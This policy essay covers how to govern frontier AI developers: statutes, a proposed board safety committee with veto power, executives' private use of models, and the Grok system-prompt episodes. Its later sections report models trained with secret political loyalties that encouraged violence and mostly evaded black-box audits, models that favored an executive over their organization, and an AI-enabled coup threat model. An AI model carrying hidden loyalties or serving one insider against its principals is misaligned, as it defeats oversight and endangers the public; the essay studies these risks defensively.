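Officials who can reject owners for lack of integrity could use that power to favor political allies. An administration could approve an ally within a week but investigate a critic for six months, and the critic's investors might leave in the meantime. Court review would offer limited protection. In the Sletteland case, the judges considered only whether the FDIC's decision was arbitrary or capricious, and an experienced official can usually give a respectable reason for a political decision.

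An AI statute could help by limiting refusals to narrow grounds, such as a fraud conviction, a ban by another regulator, false statements in the application or evidence that the buyer has misused a model before. British financial regulators must ignore the economic needs of the market when they assess a buyer, and an AI regulator could likewise be required to ignore a buyer's political views and promises of local jobs. But a buyer who wanted to use Tarn's models for a covert campaign would still pass if they had a clean record.

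For such a buyer, conditions on the purchase may be more useful than a test of character. The FDIC can attach conditions to an approval, normally with the buyer's written agreement. An AI regulator could approve a purchase of Tarn on condition that the buyer keep the ban on spying and give up any power to dismiss the committee that reviews unusual uses of the models. Officials could also use conditions to demand improper favors, so the law should require them to publish every condition and should let a court strike out any unrelated to the statutory grounds.

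## Proposals for a safety committee required by statute

US laws on frontier AI require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but each developer still decides who inside the company can stop a model. Legislators have proposed outside auditors and emergency powers for governments. Two law professors have instead proposed a compulsory committee of independent directors, more like a bank's risk committee. The records of similar committees at Boeing and Facebook suggest that it would need more power than the professors proposed.

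### What three states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

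The framework must cover internal governance, but the developer decides what that means. OpenAI can describe its Safety and Security Committee, while a competitor could put its chief executive in charge of everything. SB 53 gives directors one modest role. Employees who work on catastrophic risks can report concerns anonymously inside the company, and the directors must receive those reports at least quarterly. Tarn's directors might learn about a dangerous model this way, but SB 53 doesn't specify what they must do about it.

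New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is also similar but appears to add outside audits. None of the three appears to prescribe who sits on a developer's board.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized California's law for lacking verification. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough."

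### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a national verification system. It grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
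|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish a safety framework, hire an annual auditor, register, and report quarterly on risks from internal use |
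| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Hire a licensed organization for continuing assessments |

About five companies would be in the top tier. The annual auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, and whether the senior staff responsible for that framework had real authority. The auditor could therefore report that Tarn's head of safety was powerless, but could not make Tarn create a committee.

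The independent verification organizations would judge whether the framework itself was good enough, including for internal use. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, each organization must report at least every six months. It sends the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so management can't soften the findings before the department sees them. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the organization has another seven to judge whether that response is adequate.

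The standard is permissive. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic damage. A model that would bring $10 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, because the expected damage is $5 billion.

The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. An order could also apply to particular people or purposes, so the secretary could bar one executive from using a model without suspending it for everyone else.

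That power would rarely help against capture. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The founder's anonymous messages about a senator would not cause either kind of harm. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which could include compiling files on the ruling party's opponents if the law allowed it. The administration could also dismiss the officials who would run the system at any time.

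The FRONTIER Act was still with two House committees in early September 2026, according to LegiScan. It would displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state law about board seats might survive, but any part of it that required incident reports might not. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the earlier draft protected whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act does not, so an employee who told Commerce about a secret project would need another law to protect their job.

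### California's December 2026 bills

On December 7, 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which aims to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. According to the San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers could devote to this work. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits quarterly.

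The same office could delay the internal deployment of a new model or make a developer spend part of its computing power on reducing risks, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they use computing power, and independent reviewers would verify the reports. These could help prevent capture if they were detailed enough to show a large project with no stated purpose.

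State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced one measure that would temporarily pause recursive self-improvement and another that would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. As reported, neither senator's proposals would change who sits on a developer's board.

### Putting safety experts, employees or the public on the board

The most direct proposal, made by law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, is to amend state corporate law to require an AI Safety Committee on every AI startup's board, instead of letting each company invent its own structure. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the companies' unusual structures had not solved the conflict between safety and profit, pointing to the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024.

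The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety from universities, AI labs or other companies. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a way to hold managers to the framework. The professors modeled it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. They cite a federal regulation as the source of those committees, but that regulation mainly requires disclosure. The requirement for independent members comes from the stock exchanges.

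Their proposal leaves out most of what would make the committee hard to capture. It doesn't give the committee a veto or protect its members from removal, so Tarn's founder could appoint three respected researchers and replace any who objected to a release. The professors suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of candidates. This might help a startup find experts, but it would give investors influence over who supervises the companies they fund. The professors also describe safety as a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", although most victims of a catastrophe would own no shares.

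Older proposals would give other groups a say. In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the legal scholar Christopher Stone called for public directors at large companies and special public directors at companies that repeatedly broke the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act (2018) would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of companies with over $1 billion in revenue. Senator Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act (2018) would have set the share at a third for listed companies.

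Warren's bill would also have required three quarters of directors and three quarters of shareholders to approve political spending. At Tarn, a similar rule could make the founder's campaign much harder to hide if it counted computing power as spending.

Employee directors would know more about a company's models than most outsiders and would hear rumors sooner. But OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed Sam Altman against the board in 2023, and many employees of AI developers own stock that could make them rich. It is probably better for employees to hold only a minority of the committee's seats.

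### The duty of oversight and the Boeing suit

Delaware law already requires directors to monitor some risks. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery said directors must try in good faith to ensure they receive information about whether the company is obeying the law. They can be liable if they set up no reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. This obligation is part of the duty of loyalty, but a plaintiff must prove bad faith, and for two decades nearly all such claims failed.

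*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to oversee a company. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject, and managers had not told it about worrying test results. Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder's suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled.

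The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, and directors had relied on whatever management chose to tell them. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing had already set up a safety committee in 2019. The settlement added a director with relevant expertise and an ombudsperson for employees who did certification work on the government's behalf.

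In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Nobody died. Within weeks, experts convened by the aviation regulator reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and its workers over safety. Boeing's safety committee, which had existed for more than four years, may have prevented other accidents, but it evidently had not ensured that the factory tracked missing bolts.

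The duty of oversight has another limit that matters for AI. When hackers used software from the company SolarWinds to break into government networks, shareholders sued its directors for ignoring cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022, even though the board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The court treated poor security as a business risk and found that the shareholders had not shown that directors knowingly let the company break a law.

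An AI developer's directors could raise a similar defense, because few laws require a model to be safe. A statute creating a safety committee would weaken that defense, because a board that left the committee's seats empty would be breaking the law. But shareholders could still sue only after something had gone wrong. The plaintiffs who sued Blue Bell and Boeing relied on company records, and Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to such records in 2025.

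### Facebook's privacy committee

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, fined Facebook (now Meta) $5 billion for breaking earlier promises about privacy. The settlement also required the company to set up a privacy committee of independent directors.

The terms are much stronger than Fan and Nguyen's. A separate independent committee nominates the privacy committee's members, and removing one takes a supermajority vote, so Mark Zuckerberg can't do it alone despite having most of the shareholders' votes. The privacy committee approves the company's compliance officers, and only that committee can remove them. An outside assessor reviews the privacy program. Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance, and a false certificate could expose him to criminal penalties.

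But the committee can't veto a product launch, even one it thinks is unlawful, despite its secure seats and good information. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it left in place the business model that had led to the violations. Fan and Nguyen note that the FTC later accused Meta of breaking the new order too, partly over data from a messaging app for children, though the accusation doesn't prove that the committee failed.

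### What a model statute could contain

An effective committee for AI developers would combine Facebook's protection against removal with a veto like the one OpenAI's committee has. A statute for the FRONTIER Act's top tier might contain the following rules, with illustrative numbers.

- The committee has three members, who are full directors. Shareholders other than the founder elect one, employees elect another by secret ballot, and a regulator picks the third from candidates named by a scientific academy. Each serves a single six-year term, so nobody has to please anyone to be reappointed.
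- Only a court can remove a member, and only for neglect, a serious conflict of interest or misconduct such as leaking secrets.
- The company gives the committee 0.5% of its AI spending for its own staff and lawyers. For the smallest company covered, that would be about $17 million a year, enough for perhaps 25 technical specialists.
- The committee's staff can read computing logs, test results and incident reports without asking management. Engineers must report serious incidents to them within 24 hours, and the company may not punish anyone for doing so.
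- Two members can stop a release, a training run, the first internal use of a new model or any internal project above a certain size. They can do so because of serious danger, or because someone plans to use a model for covert political work, spying on private citizens or evading the committee.
- The committee has 14 days to decide after it receives a complete file, and can extend this once by 30 days. If it misses the deadline, the company may go ahead.
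- If the committee splits two to one over a danger, two thirds of the board can override the veto, as long as the dissenting member agrees. The company must appeal to a court to lift a unanimous veto or any veto of misuse.
- The company tells the regulator about every override on the same day and sends it both sides' reasons. It then waits ten days, so that the regulator can ask a court to intervene.

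Dividing the appointments makes it harder for one person to control the committee. A founder who wins the employees' loyalty and an administration that controls the regulator would each control only a third of the votes. A state that adopted these rules would still face constitutional objections to applying them to companies incorporated elsewhere.

### A disputed release at Tarn

Suppose Tarn's founder chose six of its nine directors, and the other three form the committee. On June 1, management asks to release a new model on June 15. The committee's staff notice that in April, Tarn tested whether the model could help design a dangerous virus, but a final round of training has since made the model more capable. Tarn repeats the test and submits a complete file on June 10, so the committee must decide by June 24.

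The new result is just below the company's limit. Two members want outside biologists to spend six weeks testing the model. The member elected by the employees thinks the safeguards are good enough. On June 22, the committee blocks the release by two votes to one.

A competitor launches a similar model two days later, and the founder calls a board meeting for June 26. The board overrides the veto by seven votes to two. Tarn sends the regulator both sets of reasons that evening and can't release the model before July 6.

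The regulator's experts think the danger is real but unlikely. They doubt a court would stop the release, so they ask Tarn to limit the model's biology features to approved laboratories until the biologists have finished. Tarn agrees because a lawsuit might cause a longer delay. The model comes out on July 6, three weeks late.

The two cautious members lost the vote, but the process corrected an outdated test and kept the riskiest features away from most users. It also created evidence that the directors had been warned, so they could not claim otherwise if someone later used the model to make a weapon.

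The committee could stop the founder's campaign against the senator. Its staff would see a large computing job with no credible purpose and ask the engineers about it. Even if the employees' member supported the founder, the other two members could block the project, and the board couldn't override them. The founder would then need a court's permission to continue, and asking for it would likely reveal the secret campaign.

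The founder could still avoid detection by giving the job a respectable title, running it in many small pieces, or running a copy of the model on rented computers elsewhere, where the staff would not see it at all. The committee could reduce these risks by checking projects at random and controlling who may copy the weights.

### Would part-time directors be any use?

Directors who meet a few times a year can't keep up with a field that changes every month. At Tarn, the staff found the outdated test, which the members might never have noticed. Members still need their own expertise for when the staff disagree.

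Expert members are hard to find, however. Most people who understand frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one, or hope to. Excluding all of them would leave a committee that is easy to mislead. A law could let former employees serve if they sold their shares, and require members to work at least half-time. It could also bar members from taking a job with any frontier developer for two years after their terms end.

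Delay is a more expensive problem. If Tarn expected its model to earn $5 billion in its first quarter, a three-week delay would cost it about $1.15 billion. That might be worth it if the danger were serious, but a cautious committee could impose that cost several times a year. Some delays would make people less safe, for example if the new model fixed a flaw in the old one. The statute should let a company release an urgent repair while the committee reviews everything else.

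A veto also helps any competitor that doesn't have to wait. OpenAI's management might be less willing to accept its committee's delays if a rival were about to overtake the company. In Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, legislators from California, New York and Illinois urged the leading developers to agree to pace their work together, with independent verification. If developers kept to such a pact, a committee could ask for more tests without its company losing the market to a rival. But there is no sign yet that foreign developers would join.

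Over time, the committee might become a formality. Members could grow friendly with management or, like some bank directors, lose much of their time to compliance work. Publishing the number of delays, vetoes and overrides each year would make this easier to spot. A committee that approved 40 models without asking a question would need to explain why. But a low number of vetoes wouldn't prove that the committee had become a formality, because management might have learned to fix problems before asking for approval.

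### Leaving the job to auditors or regulators

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers to rely on specialist verifiers and have the Commerce Department intervene only in an emergency. Verifiers can compare several developers and have no loyalty to any one company's staff. Commerce could revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier that had warned the developer and recommended adequate repairs would be exempt, which gives verifiers a reason to put their doubts in writing.

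But a developer would choose and pay its own verifier, and might avoid one with a reputation for being strict. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Verifiers could recommend changes but not stop a release. California has meanwhile chosen a voluntary version, SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027. It creates verification organizations and sets standards for their independence, according to Senator Jerry McNerney.

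A regulator with inspectors inside each company could do most of what the committee does, with more legal power and no duty to shareholders. That is probably the better design against a reckless founder, but it is more dangerous if the government wants to misuse a model, since the same administration could both request a project and approve it.

A committee could refuse a request for political spying even if the regulator's appointee supported it. The committee would still need auditors to check that the logs it reads are complete. The regulator would remain the final check on overrides, but under the model statute it could not overturn a veto of political spying. An official who wanted the spying to go ahead would have to defend it before a judge.

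## Limits on executives' private use of the strongest models

A committee with a veto over internal use can block only the projects it hears about. A chief executive could ask an unreleased model to plan a campaign against a politician without bringing any decision to the board. Legislators could address this by regulating how executives use their company's models.

### Three ways AI could help a leader take power

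The best-known case for such rules is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought. They argue that AI more capable than people could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI could reduce a leader's need for other people's cooperation.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Some loyalty of this kind may appear without anyone intending it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models that reported to an organization's chief executive. The models acted to benefit the executive personally, even at the organization's expense. The tests used simulated business decisions, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would help with a coup.

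The people who build a model could also make it secretly loyal to themselves, while it appears to serve everyone. The Forethought report describes a scenario in which military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. A secretly loyal model that helped build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them.

The remaining concern is that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design while everyone else used weaker models. This advantage normally shrinks when a developer releases its model. But Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies worry that some models are too dangerous to release. If a developer kept such a model for its own use, its leaders could have exclusive access for much longer.

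Some of the capabilities the report anticipated now exist. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A coup would still require control over soldiers and police, most of whom are human. A secret political campaign like the one at Tarn would require much less, so it is probably the more immediate danger.

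The report recommends that developers:

- write rules against helping with coups into their models' guidelines and their government contracts, and have independent teams test whether the models comply;
- audit models, training data and training code for secret loyalties;
- make security strong enough to stop even senior executives from getting a model without safeguards;
- share information about what their models can do and how they use computing power, and give several independent groups access to the strongest models.

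Governments should require these measures through regulation, legislation and the terms on which they buy AI. The report also recommends that both the executive and the legislature have enough technical expertise to oversee developers. Government AI should not serve a political party, military AI should come from several suppliers, and no one person should command enough of it to stage a coup. The report warns against merging frontier development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

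### How a chief executive could bypass an intact board

Suppose Tarn has a fully independent board and a committee that nobody can dismiss. The founder asks an engineer for a version of the newest model that never refuses a request. Developers make such versions for testing, so the engineer sees nothing odd. The founder then writes a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request, telling the model to treat work against the senator as routine market research.

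This takes an afternoon and involves no contract, new employee or large payment, so nothing about it appears in the board papers. A technology control plan like those at defense contractors could stop the founder from copying the model's weights, but the founder only needs to use the model where it already runs.

### The changes to Grok

Changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, show how easily people inside a company can alter a model's instructions. In February 2025, Grok's instructions required it to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Newsday, 2025).

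Someone changed Grok's instructions again at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or video games. Nearly two days later, xAI said that an employee had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" that broke company policy. CNN noted that xAI did not identify the employee. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

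Outsiders noticed that Grok was repeating a view Musk often posts. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, inferred from the nearly identical replies that someone had hard-coded them. Her inference fits xAI's account of how the change happened, but it is not evidence that Musk ordered it.

In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views it could substantiate. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media." But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, found it unclear whether Musk was behind the changes and what he intended.

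Musk's involvement is clearer in another case. Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation, and Musk said he would "fix that by morning." According to WBUR (2025), the new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of his.

The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used. FlowingData (2025) reports that by July 11, the prompt updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right and about a third to the left. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* concluded that the slant was a deliberate editorial choice. The leftward movement of some answers suggests that a system prompt is a crude way to control a model's politics.

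Some changes may have been accidents. Grok praised Adolf Hitler during a 16-hour period that began late on July 7. xAI blamed a code update that had unintentionally added outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, listed the instructions it blamed, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." The Decoder instead linked the episode to xAI's deliberate instruction to be politically incorrect.

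That month, users also found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. xAI said that when someone asked for the model's opinion, it inferred that it should agree with Musk or the company. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI then instructed it to rely on its own analysis. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok 4 deferred to its owner without being told to.

These episodes were not necessarily capture, because a company can lawfully give its chatbot a political slant. But outsiders learned of them only because Grok was publicly available. Users noticed the May change within hours, and the Times could repeat its questions because it had the old instructions. Outsiders would not be able to use an unreleased model at Tarn or read its instructions. The review that xAI promised might not restrain an owner, since the reviewers work for him.

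### How banks limit loans to insiders

Bank executives also control something valuable that they might want for themselves. In 1977 Bert Lance resigned as President Jimmy Carter's budget director after investigators examined, among other things, large overdrafts at a Georgia bank he had run. Congress tightened the limits on loans to insiders the next year.

The current rules, known as Regulation O, appear in eCFR's *Loans to Executive Officers, Directors, and Principal Shareholders of Member Banks*. They cover executives, directors, anyone with more than 10% of a class of voting shares, and companies those people control. They also cover political committees that an insider controls or that will benefit the insider.

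An insider must borrow on substantially the same terms as an unconnected customer. Once a person's loans from the bank exceed $500,000, or a lower threshold at very small banks, a majority of the entire board must approve any further loan in advance. The borrower can't join the discussion or vote. Executives face tighter limits. They can borrow any amount to buy a home or educate their children, but generally no more than $100,000 for other purposes.

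The bank must survey its insiders every year and record the amount and terms of each loan to them. If a member of the public asks, it must name the executives and principal shareholders who have large loans. An insider who knowingly accepts an unauthorized loan also breaks the rules, and regulators can fine individuals as well as the bank.

A similar law for AI developers could treat computing power and access to models the way Regulation O treats credit. Tarn's founder could use a model on the same terms as other employees, with the same refusals and monitoring. If the founder wanted to use it for a political ally or another company the founder owned, the directors would have to approve the project without the founder present. Regulation O also treats a loan to someone else as a loan to the insider if the insider gets the benefit. An equivalent rule would stop the founder from avoiding the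 limits by having an assistant type the requests.

A dollar limit can work for a bank's loans to its executives because a small loan does little damage. But an executive at an AI company might need only $50 of computing power to get a plan for discrediting a senator. Limits on executives' use of AI would therefore have to depend on a project's purpose and the model's safeguards, as well as the project's size.

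### Duties for internal use

A statute could begin by requiring written rules on what people inside the company may do with its models. Research, testing and ordinary office work would need no special permission. The rules would ban covert political work, spying on private citizens and attempts to evade oversight, and would apply to the founder as well as the staff. Management could not change the rules without the board's consent and notice to the regulator.

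Sensitive uses would need approval from at least two people, including one who does not report to the chief executive. These could include running a model without its usual safeguards, changing the system prompt of a widely used internal model, and training a model to treat a particular person or company differently. In an emergency, such as a cyberattack on the company, one person could go ahead and seek the second approval within a day.

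The company would also keep a log that executives could not alter. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. An outside auditor would hold a copy, because an executive who controlled the whole system could otherwise recalculate every code. The founder might still order engineers to turn the log off, so any gap should trigger an automatic report to the committee.

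Safety staff and outside overseers would need access to the same models as the executives, at the same time and with enough computing power to use them properly. Otherwise, an executive could use the newest model to disguise a project while the people checking the logs relied on an older one.

### Whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty

Outside audits are the least certain of these duties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested them on three small open models that had been given a secret loyalty to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model was supposed to encourage violence, sabotage or terrorism. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

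The models showed the trained loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 1 in 100 conversations about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty by questioning the models, giving them the start of an answer to complete, and using an automated auditor. They varied how much the auditor knew. The handwritten questions and prompts revealed nothing unless the auditor knew which politician the model favored, even if the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in only 17% of attempts.

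Auditors could also make false accusations. When the automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits before any loyalty training.

Checking the training data was more promising. Another AI model read random samples and picked out harmful examples even when they were a small part of the data, though it became less precise as they grew rarer. Training still instilled the loyalty when only about one example in 32 was harmful. At that rate, an auditor who read 100 random examples would expect to see about three harmful ones.

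These were small models with a narrow loyalty, and the auditors could not examine the models' internal workings, which might have revealed more. Still, the results suggest that the law should require companies to give auditors the training data and code as well as the finished model. Auditors would also need records showing that the company used this data to train the model, because an executive who planted a loyalty could give them a copy with the evidence removed.

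### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's published rules on internal use are mainly about models that misbehave. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for SB 53, covers some internal use, but only for risks from models circumventing oversight. It also protects the weights of unreleased models with detailed logs and a requirement that several people approve access. A law could extend these kinds of control to executives' use of the models.

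The framework lists influence operations and election interference as risks, but OpenAI describes its approach to them as exploratory and expects to address them largely by monitoring models after deployment. Monitoring customers would not catch an executive who used an unreleased model inside the company.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model that could work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that employees' use had revealed failures that earlier tests missed. According to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026), the company later restored limited access. The pause shows that a developer can withdraw a model from its own staff, although management made the decision.

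OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them publicly.

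This order makes sense if the main internal danger is models disobeying their instructions. It works less well against a disloyal executive, because a monitor designed to detect disobedience may find nothing wrong when a model does exactly what the chief executive asks.

### Slower research, surveillance and powerful overseers

Developers could object that these duties would slow research. OpenAI's expanded monitoring already adds about 20% to the computing needed for development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI evidently thought some delay was worthwhile, since its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how new safeguards are guiding the pace of its work. Checks on executives could use many of the same monitoring systems, which would reduce the extra burden. Requiring approval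 for thousands of routine experiments would cause more delay, so the list of sensitive uses should be short.

Executives could also use the logs to watch employees. Many people at AI developers use models all day, and a complete log might include an engineer's draft complaint to a regulator. A chief executive who could search the log could easily find whistleblowers. The law could let only the committee's staff search the full log, require a written reason for each search, and require that ordinary employees' requests be deleted after a few months. Executives' requests should stay in the log for years, because executives can do more damage and are better able to hide it.

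The overseers could become a new point of control. For example, an official with access to Tarn's strongest model might use it to help the ruling party. Overseers should therefore follow the same rules as executives, and someone from a different body should check their use of the models.

The Forethought report proposes giving several independent groups access to the strongest models, so that no one group has a monopoly. That makes secret political use harder, but it also means more people could steal a model or use it to build a weapon. A reasonable compromise would be to give overseers wide access to the models with safeguards on, without sharing the weights. Versions without safeguards would stay inside the company, and nobody, including the founder, could run one alone.

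## California's board quotas and the constitutional limits on state mandates

California is an obvious place to require a safety committee, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. In 2018 and 2020 the state passed laws on who had to sit on the boards of public companies based in California, and courts blocked both because they classified people by sex or race. A safety committee requirement wouldn't do that, but it would raise another problem, because California would be telling companies incorporated in Delaware how to choose their directors.

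### What the quotas required

The 2018 law, SB 826, required every public company with its main office in California, wherever it was incorporated, to have at least one woman on its board by the end of 2019. By the end of 2021, a board of five needed two women and a larger board needed three, according to JURIST's *California judge rules law requiring gender-inclusive boards of directors violates state constitution* (2022). Companies could comply by adding a seat instead of replacing a male director. A quarter of California's public companies had no female directors when the law passed, according to the California Secretary of State's *Women on Boards*.

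AB 979, passed in 2020, required boards to have one to three directors, depending on the board's size, from groups the law called underrepresented. These groups were specified racial and ethnic minorities and people who identified as gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender. Both laws set fines of $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for later ones.

California never collected a fine under SB 826. The Post Millennial's *California law requiring corporate boards to seat self-identified women ruled unconstitutional* reported that about half of the more than 700 companies required to file disclosures did not, and that a state official testified her office had never intended to fine anyone. Before the governor signed the bill, the secretary of state warned him that collecting the fines would probably exceed the office's authority. A $300,000 fine would also hardly matter to a frontier developer.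 If Tarn's new model earned $5 billion in its first quarter, it would bring in that amount about every eight minutes.

### How the laws failed in court

Creighton Meland, a shareholder in the California company OSI Systems, sued over SB 826 in federal court in 2019. The trial judge dismissed the case because the law regulated companies, not shareholders. In June 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it. The court held that Meland had plausibly claimed an injury of his own, because the law required or encouraged shareholders to discriminate when they voted, according to Midpage's *Creighton Meland v. Shirley Weber*. A founder whose votes counted for less under a safety committee law could probably sue on similar grounds, even if the company accepted the law.

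Three California taxpayers brought the decisive cases, both called Crest v. Padilla, asking state courts in Los Angeles to stop officials from spending public money on the quotas. In April 2022 one judge held that AB 979 violated the equal protection clause of California's constitution, which limits the government's power to treat similar people differently. In May another judge ruled the same way on SB 826 after a trial. She found no evidence that legislators had considered gender-neutral alternatives, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Another California Board Diversity Statute Struck Down in Court* (2022).

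The state appealed and won a temporary pause of the two orders, but the appeals court ended the pause that December (Posner, 2022, *California Appeals Court reinstates injunctions against California Board diversity laws*). In *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Weber* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California then ruled against AB 979 as well, treating it as a racial quota, which the US Constitution forbids whatever the state's reasons. The California Secretary of State still lists the 2022 judgments as barring any spending on either law and no longer collects the data.

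A law that required safety experts on a board would face a much easier equal protection test. Courts normally accept a distinction between frontier developers and other companies, or between experts and everyone else, if it is rationally related to a legitimate aim. Legislators could still trigger a stricter test by accident, for example by requiring directors to be citizens. The outside directors of foreign-owned defense contractors must be US citizens, but California could not safely copy that rule because courts are very skeptical of most state laws that exclude lawful immigrants.

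### Which state governs the boardroom

The internal affairs doctrine leaves a company's governance to the state where it is incorporated. The best-known test of whether California can override that doctrine is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Vantagepoint Venture v. Examen, Inc.* (2005).

Examen, a Delaware company that made legal billing software, had agreed to merge with a subsidiary of the publisher Reed Elsevier. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm, owned 83% of Examen's preferred stock but had only 13.5% of the total vote. Delaware law had all the shareholders vote together, so VantagePoint could not stop the merger by itself. California law required each class of stock to approve the merger separately, which would have given VantagePoint a veto.

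VantagePoint relied on section 2115 of California's corporations code, which covers a company incorporated elsewhere if more than half of its business, measured by property, payroll and sales, is in California and people with California addresses hold more than half of its voting securities. For these companies, California law replaces the home state's law on many subjects, including how shareholders elect and remove directors and how careful directors must be.

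Examen sued in Delaware, and VantagePoint sued in California five days later. The California court waited for Delaware's decision. Delaware's supreme court applied Delaware law, reasoning that a company might meet section 2115's tests one year and fail them the next, so its directors and shareholders would never be sure which rules applied.

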